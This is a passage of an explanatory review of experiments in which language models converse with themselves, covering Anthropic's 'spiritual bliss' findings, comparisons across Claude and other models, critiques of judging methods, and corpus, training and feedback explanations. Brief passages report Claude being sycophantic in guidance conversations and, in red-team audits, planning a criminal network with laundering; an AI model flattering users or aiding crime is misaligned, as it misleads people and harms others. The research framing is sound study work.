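### How the instruction decides whether a loop settles

Repetition doesn't always lead to settling. Tacheny (2025, *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*) ran two 50-round loops with the same small model, both starting from a sentence about music connecting people across cultures and generations. In one loop, the model was told to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. In the other, it was told to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way".

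Tacheny turned each sentence into an embedding and compared the embeddings on a similarity scale adjusted to match human judgements. In the fluency loop, consecutive sentences usually scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original mostly stayed below 0.2. Tacheny calls the fluency loop contractive and the negation loop exploratory.

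The fluency loop looks more settled under a looser definition of a cluster, meaning a run of similar sentences. There were five clusters under the strictest setting, two under the middle setting and only one under the loosest. Embeddings also hide the kind of cycle that Wang and colleagues found, where the wording alternates but the meaning barely changes, because phrases such as "stunning landscapes" and "breathtaking landscapes" have similar embeddings.

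The negation loop may be repeating itself in a way that Tacheny's method can't detect. The method requires consecutive sentences to be similar, so it would miss even a perfect alternation between a claim and its opposite. The low similarity to the original sentence about music rules out a return to that sentence, but not a cycle among others. Comparing each sentence with the one from two rounds earlier would have tested for this alternation.

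Tacheny's experiment shows that the instruction can make a large difference to how the loop behaves. Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls this behavior, but the experiment used only one model and one starting sentence, so it can't show how much the model matters. In Perez and colleagues' chains, the position of the attractors varied between models.

### Settling without a conversation

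Many of these loops settle even though none of them contains a conversation. The models have no partner to thank and no reason to discuss consciousness, and translation programs have no personality to express. Self-talk therefore doesn't need any of these things to settle, although they may influence where it ends.

The loops also differ from self-talk in that most of them pass on only the latest text, not the whole transcript. The paraphrasing experiment that included one earlier version suggests that more history can lengthen a cycle without removing it, but that model had explicit instructions not to repeat itself.

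The other difference is that every loop here has a task. Perez and colleagues' results suggest that the starting text matters less as the task gets looser. Their task closest to an open conversation, "continue this text", is still an instruction, and a model given no instruction may behave differently from one given a very loose instruction.

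## What models do when they talk to themselves

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the source of the Claude Opus 4 conversations mentioned earlier, made self-talk widely known. The researchers gave the copies prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and counted the words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

### From greeting to silence

Most of these conversations began with greetings and questions about what it was like to be an AI, then turned almost at once to consciousness. Each reply agreed warmly with the previous message and went a little further. In one conversation, a copy wrote that they had travelled "from uncertainty to cosmic participation", and the other repeated the phrase in its answer.

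The copies then moved from philosophy to expressing thanks, and later to spiritual language with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji and stage directions. Near the end of the example, one copy sent a folded-hands emoji and the word "Silence", and the other answered "Perfect stillness". In other conversations, the copies sent each other blank space. They drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned gods or other supernatural beings.

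The counts show how alike the conversations were:

| Word or emoji | Share of conversations | Average uses per conversation | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| "dance" | 99% | 60.0 | 531 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| "love" | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| Dizzy star | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 |
| Folded hands | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
| Om symbol | 32% | 10.6 | 180 |
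| Spiral | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

Dancing came up in 198 of the 200 conversations, which is more telling than the mentions of consciousness. Two AI models with nothing else to talk about might well discuss consciousness, but they could do so without mentioning dancing. Its frequency shows that the copies were converging on a style as well as a subject.

The averages can mislead, though. The 200 conversations averaged 15 spirals each, or about 3,000 in total, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them and the other 199 had fewer than 300 combined.

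### What the 90 to 100 per cent refers to

The card reports that the copies explored consciousness, self-awareness or their own existence in 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, usually starting early on. This figure is often misread as the share of conversations that ended in "spiritual bliss", Anthropic's name for the late stage. The card gives no percentage for the later spiritual themes and says only that "most" conversations had reached them by turn 30.

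The emoji counts fit "most" better than "all", since even the most common emoji was absent from a third of the conversations. But they can't be used to work out the missing percentage, because two copies can exchange blissful messages without emoji.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, the experimenter describes the first open-ended runs as more uniform than that. The conversations differed in flavour and in where they ended up, but "basically all" of them went from consciousness to gratitude to something like spiritual bliss. These may not be the same 200 conversations, and the experimenter was giving an impression from a night of reading transcripts, not a count.

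### When the copies can leave, or have work to do

The best evidence about the late, blissful stage comes from conversations that the copies of Claude Opus 4 were able to end. They typically stopped when they were thanking each other. The model therefore seems to discuss consciousness and express gratitude whether or not it can leave, but to reach bliss mainly when it has to continue.

This also bears on whether the model "wants" to be in that state. Claude Opus 4's comments on a transcript are a poor guide to what it does in a conversation. When Anthropic showed it transcripts of the longer conversations, its responses expressed surprise and delight and concluded that such conversations should continue, but copies that could have continued usually stopped well before reaching that state.

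Claude Opus 4 sometimes entered the bliss state even when a conversation started with an unrelated task. Anthropic ran automated audits in which another AI system played a user and tried to provoke bad behavior. In about 13 per cent of them, the model entered the state within 50 turns. One audit began with the model planning a criminal network, including cryptocurrency laundering and encrypted kill switches, and ended with the characters for "one" and "emptiness" and a title of the Buddha. Anthropic reported no other comparable state in the audits.

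This is stronger evidence for an attractor than the open-ended runs, because the openings were so different. However, a later round of audits conflicts with it. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.1 describes 1,160 conversations with each of three models, including the original Claude Opus 4. The conversations lasted between 24 and 64 turns, and a scorer checked them for unprompted statements on spiritual themes. Such statements were rare, with no clear difference between models. At a rate of 13 per cent, about 150 of Claude Opus 4's conversations would have contained them, which is too many to count as rare.

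The addendum doesn't discuss the difference. Anthropic had updated its auditor in the meantime, and the company warns that absolute scores depend heavily on which scenarios the auditor runs. The 13 per cent is therefore best read as the result of one set of audits, not as the general rate at which Claude Opus 4 stops its work to meditate.

### How the endings changed between Claude models

In April 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of several Claude models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with itself, starting from different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of the conversations for Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

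The endings changed too, with the bliss ending appearing in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onward. The table lists the models for which both a subject and an ending are available. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary, estimated the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5's emoji endings from the card's chart.

| Model | Most common subject | Ending |
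|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Single emoji (about 65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to end (55%) |

In one conversation, two copies of Claude Mythos Preview questioned each other's sincerity, wrote a sonnet about it and then tried to stop. One copy promised not to reply if the other sent another symbol. The other thanked it and sent a handshake symbol, but the first copy sent a turtle symbol when the script prompted it for another message.

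Emoji use fell and then rose again over three successive versions of Claude Opus. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2. With Claude Opus 4.6, more than half of the conversations shrank to exchanges of single emoji.

The new figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that consciousness was the dominant topic in about 35 per cent of Claude Opus 4's conversations, far below the 90 to 100 per cent reported in 2025. But the 2025 figure counts every conversation that explored consciousness or the model's own existence. A conversation with five turns on consciousness and 25 on gratitude could therefore count towards the 2025 figure but not the new one.

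The definition of bliss also seems to have become narrower. In the 2026 comparison, it means long sequences of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while exchanges of blank space are a separate category. In 2025, silence was part of the bliss state. Anthropic had called Claude Opus 4.1 an incremental update that behaved very similarly to Claude Opus 4, so the change in definition probably explains much of the gap between "most" and 32 per cent. The disappearance of bliss from the 4.5 generation onward is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic judged all the models in the 2026 comparison by the same categories.

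The comparison doesn't include more recent models. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 between June and September 2026. Their contents pages list interviews with the model and tests of its task preferences, but no section on self-talk.

### What happens when the partner only says "hi"

Some of these endings may not require a second copy of the model. Anthropic also tested how Claude Mythos Preview responds when a user repeatedly sends only "hi". For about seven turns, the model remarked on the pattern. It then began a form of entertainment, often a serial story with a growing cast of animals, and developed it over the next 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

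The simulated partner here never thanked the model, agreed with it or introduced a subject, yet the model's replies still ended up almost empty. These replies resemble the emoji endings in self-talk, although the model wrote epic stories in between.

The ending an experimenter reports can also depend heavily on when they stop. At turn 30, where many self-talk experiments stop, the model seemed to have settled into storytelling, but much later it seemed to have settled into single emoji.

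### Other developers' models

Models from other companies end up in different states. Aryaj and colleagues catalogued these states in February 2026 by running one conversation per model for each of five seed prompts.

Copies of GPT-5.2 usually started designing procedures. In one conversation they drafted a "Growth Contract" for somebody's career, with numbered versions and conditions for passing each stage. They needed to know whose career it was before they could go further. One copy said it had no job and asked for the other's details. The other chose engineering and proposed four projects, including a better way for customers to recover their accounts.

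Grok's conversations turned into what the researchers call word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the others. In one run, its copies analysed each other's honesty, agreed that they had reached a natural end and exchanged several blank messages. Then one of them said that trading silence was "just the recursive loop in its final form", and they said goodbye again. This fits Anthropic's finding that the bliss ending had disappeared by the 4.5 generation.

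Two versions of Olmo, the open model family described earlier, had no characteristic ending. Some of their conversations turned into long farewells about harbours, tides and guiding stars, reworded every time, while others stayed on a variety of subjects. So a model's conversations with itself don't have to end the same way, although a list of the most striking endings could easily suggest that they do.

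The catalogue also mixes descriptions of a conversation's subject, such as "designs procedures", with descriptions of its form, such as "repeats itself word for word". GPT-5.2's conversation about climbing fits both, because it became an analysis of how gyms grade their routes and then an exchange of the same two short sentences on that subject. Whether this conversation counts as having the model's usual ending depends on which description the researcher uses.

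### Spiritual endings outside Claude

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found something like spiritual bliss, which had seemed peculiar to Claude, in models from three other developers. They ran five dialogues between two copies of each of seven models. Each dialogue opened with "Hello!" and lasted 60 messages, 30 from each copy. The prompt told each copy that it was an AI agent talking to another and was free to explore anything "that calls to you".

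A language-model judge assigned each finished dialogue to one of six phases. These run from ordinary, task-focused talk, through reflection on the conversation, philosophy and gratitude, to spiritual language (phase 5) and compressed symbols or silence (phase 6). Lopez-Sola and colleagues count the last two phases as bliss.

| Mostly settled in the bliss phases | Mostly stayed in earlier phases |
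|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1 nano |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | |

The models in the left column reached the bliss phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Copies of Gemini ended by sending each other the word "Presence" in brackets, and copies of Qwen ended with "Forever in the quiet". Six of the seven models also answered surveys afterwards, and 21 of their 30 dialogues had reached the bliss phases. The four models on the left account for at most 20 of those 21, so at least one dialogue came from GPT-4.1 nano or Grok, and the division between the two columns is only a tendency.

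Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than a particular model or prompt, but their own results count against this. Three of the seven models mostly stayed out of the attractor. The researchers also turned the messages into embeddings and looked for the main dimensions along which they varied. One dimension separated the bliss dialogues from the rest, and from turn 20 onward, which model was talking accounted for 72 per cent of the variation along it.

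The opening message also mattered. All five DeepSeek dialogues that opened with "Hello!" reached bliss, but none of the three that had the same prompt and opened with an arithmetic problem did. The result therefore depends partly on a friendly greeting and a free choice of subject. DeepSeek may still have an attractor, because an attractor doesn't have to be reachable from every starting point.

### What the dialogues left behind

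Lopez-Sola and colleagues mainly wanted to see how these dialogues affected the model's later answers, so they placed each finished transcript at the start of the model's input and then asked new questions. After a dialogue, the models rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than they did without one. They also gave safe answers to harmful requests more often, except for the two Claude models, which already answered almost all of them safely.

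Safety improved more after dialogues that had reached bliss than after those that had not. But the researchers acknowledge that the two groups of dialogues came mostly from different models, which could explain the difference. With DeepSeek, even a dialogue about arithmetic reduced the share of harmful answers, so spiritual content may have little to do with the improvement.

Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted differently. It answered all 42 questions of a survey about its view of the world when its input contained no dialogue, but declined all 42 when a dialogue was included, writing that the conversation had established that it had no privileged access to the truth about its own nature. Where a conversation ends up can therefore affect what a model does next, at least while the transcript is still in its context window.

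### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reached bliss

These results seem to contradict Anthropic's, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 belongs to the generation in which the bliss ending had supposedly disappeared. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If Anthropic saw no bliss endings in 200 conversations, the true rate under its conditions was very probably below 1.5 per cent. Even at 1.5 per cent, the probability of three or more bliss endings in five dialogues would be about 3 in 100,000.

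Dialogue length doesn't explain it either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues' dialogues may have been twice as long as Anthropic's, depending on whether Anthropic's "turn" means one message or one from each side. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the bliss phases in the first half, so it would have reached them even in dialogues half as long.

The difference in definitions probably explains part of it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues require only abstract spiritual language for phase 5, whereas Anthropic looked for capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. In their example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the copies write "In peaceful silence and deep recognition" and "Complete", and one then thanks the other for an extraordinary journey. This is bliss by Lopez-Sola and colleagues' definition, but Anthropic might have classified it as silence or farewells.

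The prompt may explain some of the rest. "You may act freely" does little more than give permission. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also asked the copies to "engage authentically and thoughtfully" and to follow whatever emerges, which resembles instructions for meditation. This wording isn't enough to produce bliss on its own, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same prompt and mostly stayed in the earlier phases.

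Nobody has yet separated these explanations. A researcher could do so by running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both prompts and sorting all the transcripts by both definitions. If only the definition matters, the two prompts should produce similar transcripts.

### Judges who know what to look for

The judge's instructions make the results of Lopez-Sola and colleagues harder to interpret. The judge is told that conversations between AIs tend to converge on spiritual and abstract communication, and is then asked which phase of this process a given conversation has reached. None of the options covers a conversation that isn't part of the process.

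As a result, the judge's classifications are sometimes odd. Two copies of Grok 4.3 followed an imaginary lawsuit over a flood through hearings, a dismissal and an appeal over sanctions, and the judge put the finished dialogue in phase 1, "initialization". Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano invented a myth about a weaver and ended by discussing how to lay it out as a PDF, and the judge classified their dialogue as "gratitude emergence".

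Researchers could use the same method to tell a judge that AI conversations tend to turn into project management, and give it six phases from small talk to numbered procedures. The judge would then find that copies of GPT-5.2 had reached the final phase and that copies of Claude Opus 4 seemed stuck near the beginning. Researchers can use fixed phases to measure how far a conversation has gone towards an ending they already know about, but not to discover a different one.

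Lopez-Sola and colleagues noticed that the judge could mistake a goodbye between two copies for phase 6, since both consist of very short, repetitive messages. They therefore accepted phase 6 only if the dialogue had spent some time in phase 4 or above before the identical messages began. But phase 4 is gratitude, and people and chatbots tend to thank each other before leaving, so a long, polite farewell could pass the check with no spiritual content.

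The researchers also plotted how fast each dialogue was changing phase, and took a rate near zero in phases 5 and 6 as a sign that the model had settled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scale stops at 6 and a dialogue in phase 6 can't go higher even if its content is still changing.

Another problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. It might label its own writing as spiritual too often or too rarely. A judge from another company would be a useful check. Better still, human readers could sort the endings into groups they choose themselves, without knowing which model produced them or what the researchers expected.

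### How many conversations are enough

Five conversations per model are too few to show that an ending is nearly universal, though they can show that it is possible and perhaps that it is common. A model that reaches an ending in 55 per cent of its conversations would reach it in all five about one time in 20. With many models and many possible endings, a catalogue based on five conversations per model is likely to include a few such coincidences.

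Anthropic's results are much less affected by chance, because they come from 200 conversations per model. Chance alone would move a figure such as 32 per cent by only about six or seven points either way. But all 200 conversations started from versions of the same invitation, so the results only measure what happens after that invitation.

The last message alone can also misrepresent a conversation. If the experimenter had stopped Claude Opus 4.5 during its blank messages, the measurement would have missed the comments it was about to make on them. Averaging over the last ten messages would help, though it might mix a farewell with whatever came before. Reporting how long each conversation had been in its final state would help more, because we can be less confident in a state that began at turn 28 than in one that began at turn 12.

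### Do DeepSeek's five clusters exist?

*Mapping LLM attractor states* describes an attempt to map a model's attractors without naming them in advance. Bricknell fed DeepSeek-V3 each of the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection of people's chats with AI models. At the end of each one, he asked the model to "deeply feel into" whichever part of itself was most alive at that moment and to answer in words or sounds.

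He turned the 1,000 answers into embeddings, compressed those to 50 numbers each, and tried several clustering methods. Four of the methods found five clusters, including a "sensual / embodied" one, which he traces to the roughly 20 per cent of the conversations that were close to pornographic. When he repeated the exercise with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cluster didn't appear.

The agreement between the four methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them used the same compressed data, and this kind of compression tends to exaggerate the gaps between groups. The question put to the model is a bigger problem. A reader pointed out that it heavily influenced the answers, and suggested asking the model to describe its current processing state instead. If the clusters vanished, Bricknell would have mapped only how DeepSeek answers a request for feelings. He welcomed the suggestion but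 hadn't yet tried it.

Even if the clusters still appeared when the model was asked a different question, they wouldn't be attractors in the sense used here, because nothing repeats. The model reads one finished conversation and answers once. Bricknell could predict the cluster from the conversation moderately well, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. We would expect this if each conversation lay in the basin of some attractor, but also if the model's answers matched the mood of the conversation it had just read. To distinguish between these explanations, he would have to let the model continue from each answer and check whether conversations within a cluster became more alike.

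## Three explanations of where self-talk ends

Anthropic published the bliss conversations without explaining them. Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, told Asterisk that summer that his team had hoped somebody else would work out the cause before the interview took place. Several people have tried, and their ideas come down to three explanations:

- The corpus explanation is that a model continues self-talk the way similar texts in its training data continue.
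- The training explanation is that self-talk ends in whatever manner post-training rewarded.
- The feedback explanation is that each message makes more of the same likely, so any leaning the two copies share keeps growing.

### Continuing a familiar kind of text

The corpus explanation has three premises. First, a language model learns to continue a text as similar texts usually continue. Second, a self-talk transcript resembles certain kinds of text, such as science fiction about AIs, aimless chat, or goodbyes. Third, the model still continues text this way wherever post-training hasn't taught it to do something else. If all three are true, self-talk should end the way those texts end.

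The best-known version is nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025). As Asterisk summarizes it, developers trained models to play a helpful assistant but never defined that character. The model fills the gap with patterns from human writing, post-training, and its own predictions about what the character should be like. A user's task normally hides the gap, but two copies talking to each other have no task, so the character's interests have to come from somewhere else.

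Text about AI can influence an assistant. Claude Opus 4's training data included about 150,000 pages of transcripts from a safety experiment on an earlier Claude, and Anthropic could detect their effect on the new model's behavior. But Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher in the interview, called this a worst case, because the transcripts were in Claude's own voice and in the format Anthropic uses for training. Ordinary stories about AIs should have a much weaker effect.

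In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, a reader called evhub argued that post-training far outweighs such influences. In evhub's view, more text about misbehaving AIs might change the odds between a good and a bad character by a factor of about four, while post-training changes them by many orders of magnitude. Another reader, janus, replied that post-training can transform the influence of earlier models' writing but can hardly erase it. Evhub's argument is weaker for self-talk than for traits such as harmlessness, because developers have had little reason to train what two copies of a model do when they have no task.

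A bigger problem is that bliss doesn't look like most writing about AIs. People had already shared conversations between copies of Claude, known as the "infinite backrooms", which were full of prophecies about the end of the world. Bowman tried to get similar results with prompts in that style, but he got almost none, and bliss kept appearing instead.

Under the corpus explanation, publicity should also have made bliss more common. Later Claude models were probably trained on a good deal of writing about it, yet the bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Perhaps that writing included jokes about it, which would fit Claude Opus 4.6's frequent discussion of whether the exchange was a performance. But if the corpus explanation can account for bliss becoming either more or less common, it doesn't predict either change.

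### How people say goodbye

The corpus explanation works better for farewells. In "Opening Up Closings" (1973), the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks asked how two people manage to stop talking at the same time. Normally, when one person finishes, the other speaks, so they need a way to suspend that rule. One says "well" or "okay" without adding anything, which gives the other a chance to bring up something new. If the other also adds nothing, they can say goodbye.

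Two chatbots can do all of this except leave, because the script prompts them for another message after they say goodbye. A farewell is close to a fixed point of polite conversation because, unlike a question, it usually gets a reply of the same kind. "Hello" does too, but people follow it with a topic.

Few written conversations continue after the last goodbye, so a model has little to imitate at that point. It can reword the farewell, as the Olmo models did with references to harbours and tides, or shorten it to an emoji. This would explain why models from different developers fall into similar farewell loops, since they probably learned from much the same conversations.

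This explanation doesn't account for why copies of GPT-5.2 kept proposing the next version of a plan. An assistant that ends its replies by offering more help never gives its partner the empty "okay" that starts to bring a conversation to an end. The habit of offering help more likely comes from post-training.

### Is contemplation where questions run out?

Another version of the corpus explanation is that models end in contemplative language because human inquiry conventionally ends there. Anyone who keeps asking why eventually reaches questions about existence that have no accepted answers, and writers who get that far often finish with unity, mystery or silence. On this view, two copies of a model that keep following up each other's questions would finish the same way.

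Following the first link in each Wikipedia article also leads to abstract subjects, but the similarity to self-talk is weak. The subjects become more general because of how editors define them, and no similar convention makes a reply more general than the message before it. When copies of GPT-5.2 talked about climbing, they moved on to a narrower subject, how gyms grade their routes. The endings also differ, because Claude Opus 4's conversations went on from abstract ideas to dancing, emoji and blank space, whereas Wikipedia's chains stay abstract.

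Researchers could test the parallel by rating how general each message is, without knowing where it came in the conversation. A steady rise in generality would support the parallel. If the rating jumped only when the copies began discussing themselves, the jump could be explained more simply by two AIs with no task choosing the subject they had in common.

### What post-training rewards

According to the training explanation, post-training rewards warmth and agreement and, in Claude's case, curiosity and openness about its own nature. It seldom rewards choosing a subject or ending a conversation, because users normally do both. When two copies talk, there is no user, so the conversation becomes about the traits that training rewarded. This fits what Bowman told Asterisk. He said that if the models simply talk about some subject, they reach a natural stopping point, become grateful for having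 talked about it, and go on to bliss.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that training a model for one trait could bring in others, because models play characters and a character comes with all the traits people associate with it. For example, Claude will say if pressed that it feels more female than male, although Anthropic gave it a man's name. Alexander attributes this to the stereotype of the helpful female secretary. Similarly, if Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, the nearest familiar character might be "kind of a hippie", and hippies like to talk about consciousness.

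Robert Long's essay "Machines of Loving Bliss" points to a more direct source, the philosophical side of the character that Amanda Askell helped design for Claude at Anthropic. If Long is right, a Claude trained to be just as kind but less philosophical should talk less about consciousness, whereas if Alexander is right, kindness alone might be enough to produce such talk.

Some evidence suggests that Claude agrees especially readily about spirituality. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Two copies of Claude that started on spirituality would therefore offer each other little resistance. But people who raise the subject may also press harder for agreement, and the figures don't show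 that Claude steers conversations towards it.

The best objection to the training explanation is Fish's puzzle of why the same leaning dominates nearly every time when Claude has many. He could only suggest that it was "subtly stronger than the rest of them". Alexander also chose the word "hippie" after seeing the result. If the copies had ended up exchanging practical advice, Claude's helpfulness would have explained that just as well.

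A supporter can reply that end states differ between developers and change between generations of Claude, even though the models learn from overlapping collections of public text. This is only moderate evidence that the differences come from training rather than the corpus. As Bowman notes, the Claude models also differ in what Anthropic pretrained them on, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment.

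### Does Claude prefer bliss?

The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, which has a different list of three explanations, considers whether models simply prefer bliss. On this view, they normally satisfy their preferences by helping users, and bliss might be the best substitute when there are no users. One reader thought Claude's delight at the transcripts practically proved this.

One objection to the preference explanation is that Claude would probably be just as positive about many other conversations. Claude's choices between tasks also suggest other preferences, such as writing instructions for a cheap water filter, and a model free to follow its preferences could have spent the conversation doing that. Copies that could leave the conversation usually did so before reaching bliss, so preference looks like the weakest explanation.

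Another possible explanation in the post is that bliss is a kind of breakdown. Identical copies might lose track of which is which, run short of memory, or retreat from questions about consciousness that they can't settle. Memory is an unlikely cause, because 30 turns usually fit in the context window. Copies do sometimes confuse their identities, but other developers' models have the same difficulty and their conversations settle into different states.

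### Repetition that feeds itself

The feedback explanation's premise is that text already in a conversation makes similar text more likely. In self-talk, both speakers are the same model with the same biases, so each copy reads the kind of message it was already likely to write, and no one else adds anything different. Any shared bias should therefore grow until something limits it.

The evidence for the first premise is strong when the repetition is exact. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words. They repeated each sentence 100 times and measured the probability that a 750-million-parameter model assigned to each word. More than 90 per cent of the words were more probable the second time a sentence appeared than the first. In the paper's example, "oranges" is more probable after "I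 love oranges. I love" than after "I love". The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off.

Sentences that were already likely gained the most. This matters for self-talk because a copy's partner mostly writes sentences to which the copy itself would assign a high probability.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the same effect in models with up to 30 billion parameters, and showed that repeating even a single token can start it. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the models said it in the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it.

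*Circular Reasoning* (2026) proposes that repetition reinforces itself. When a model predicts the next token, it gives most weight to the beginning of the text and to the most recent part. Once repetitions fill the recent part, the model gives that part even more weight and becomes more confident in repeating the same tokens.

Such loops can't be simple imitation, because people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. Only 0.02 per cent of the sentences in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used were consecutive repeats. But the training text does affect how strongly models tend to repeat themselves. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, cited in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more.

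Feedback may not be the only cause of repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites research suggesting that models also repeat themselves when they are uncertain about what comes next. A model that has to send another message after a goodbye could well be uncertain in this way.

The feedback explanation is weakest when it extends from words to themes. These experiments show that a word or sentence becomes more likely after it has appeared, but not that thanking someone in one way makes a model more likely to thank them in another. That effect is plausible but needs to be measured separately. Exact loops have also become less common in ordinary assistants. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), several models trained to follow instructions hardly loop at all, although severe looping has returned in models that write out long reasoning before they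 answer.

### A leaning that compounds

A simple equation shows how feedback could turn a slight leaning into an extreme one. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are not measurements. Let x be how strongly a message shows some trait, such as spiritual language, with x = 0 for an ordinary message. The next message then shows the trait to the degree

x′ = ax + b

Here a is the share of the trait that a reply carries over from the previous message, and b is the amount the model adds by itself. If a is between 0 and 1, the trait's level x settles at b/(1 − a), the solution of x = ax + b. The table starts from an ordinary message and uses b = 0.1 throughout.

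| Feedback strength a | First reply | After 30 replies | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.57 | 2.0 |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 2.27 | 5.0 |

The feedback strength a determines how far the leaning grows, and b determines its direction. If b were −0.1, every result would have the opposite sign. The first reply is the same in every row, so testing single replies would measure b but not a. Claude's leaning could therefore be too small to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, as Alexander claims, and still lead to an extreme ending.

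When a is close to 1, small changes in it also have a large effect on the final level. Lowering a from 0.95 to 0.9 halves that level. A developer could therefore make an ending much milder by training a model to echo its partner a little less, without changing how spiritual its replies to ordinary messages are.

The equation also shows why the original "gavagai" chain doesn't magnify the learners' prior. There, the probability p of language A follows p′ = 0.4p + 0.36, which settles at 0.36/0.6, or 60 per cent, the same as the prior. Learners who carry over more from the previous speaker add less of their own. Alexander's explanation instead requires a model that carries over its partner's warmth and still adds its usual amount, as the copies of Claude Opus 4 seemed to do.

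Being "subtly stronger" does not explain Fish's puzzle well. With a = 0.95, two traits with b = 0.10 and b = 0.09 end at 2.0 and 1.8, so neither dominates. A trait that carries over better can overtake both, since one with b = 0.05 and a = 0.98 eventually reaches 2.5. The trait that dominates a long conversation may therefore be the one the copies repeat most faithfully, even if it is barely visible in a single reply. Traits could also compete for space in each message, as the colours do in an urn with strong reinforcement.

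Spiritual language might carry over from one message to the next especially well because it is hard to disagree with. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that conversations drift towards claims neither side can contradict, and "everything is one" leaves little to dispute. A researcher could test this by giving a model single messages on different themes and measuring how much of each theme remains in the reply.

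### Why the conversation goes quiet

Clara Collier, one of the Asterisk interviewers, raised the best objection to the feedback explanation. If each copy exaggerates what the other said, the conversation should grow more manic, but it winds down instead. Bowman described long runs that went from manic to peaceful to almost empty, with many empty turns and then a single candle emoji.

Her objection holds for the simple equation. When a is between 0 and 1, the trait moves steadily towards its final level, so it can't rise and then fall. Fish answered that the conversations go through "phase changes", from philosophy to mania to calm, which describes the sequence without explaining it.

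The excitement may fade because two copies that agree on everything soon run out of new material to be excited about. Suppose each message keeps 80 per cent of the previous message's excitement, and new material adds 1 to the first message and then a fifth less each time. Excitement then goes 1, 1.6, 1.92, 2.05, 2.05, 1.97, and is down to 0.29 by the twentieth message. Feedback with a limited supply of new material can thus produce both the mania and the calm. If this happens in real transcripts, new content should start falling before excitement does.

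Feedback could also amplify something other than excitement. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests four candidates: simplicity, confidence, being hard to contradict, and talk about the conversation itself. A blank message is about as simple and as hard to contradict as a message can be, so feedback that amplified either property would end in silence. But with four candidates, one will fit almost any ending. Conversations also don't always become simpler, since GPT-5.2's plans acquired more conditions with each version.

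Another explanation is that the copies are following the usual way of ending a conversation. They have finished, so they thank each other, say goodbye and have nothing left to send. Two observations support this. Copies of Claude Opus 4 that could leave usually did so when they reached the thanks. And when a user sent Claude Mythos Preview only "hi", its replies eventually shrank to an emoji or two, although the user had given it no enthusiasm to exaggerate. Most likely, feedback produces the mania, and the quiet comes from having nothing to add and no way to leave.

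### How far the explanations compete

The three explanations mostly answer different questions. Feedback explains why a conversation settles, while the corpus and post-training explain where it settles. One reader of *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* argued that the dynamics of conversation can't be the cause if copies of a GPT model end up discussing mathematics instead. This is a good argument that feedback doesn't determine the subject, but feedback could still be the reason the copies stay on it.

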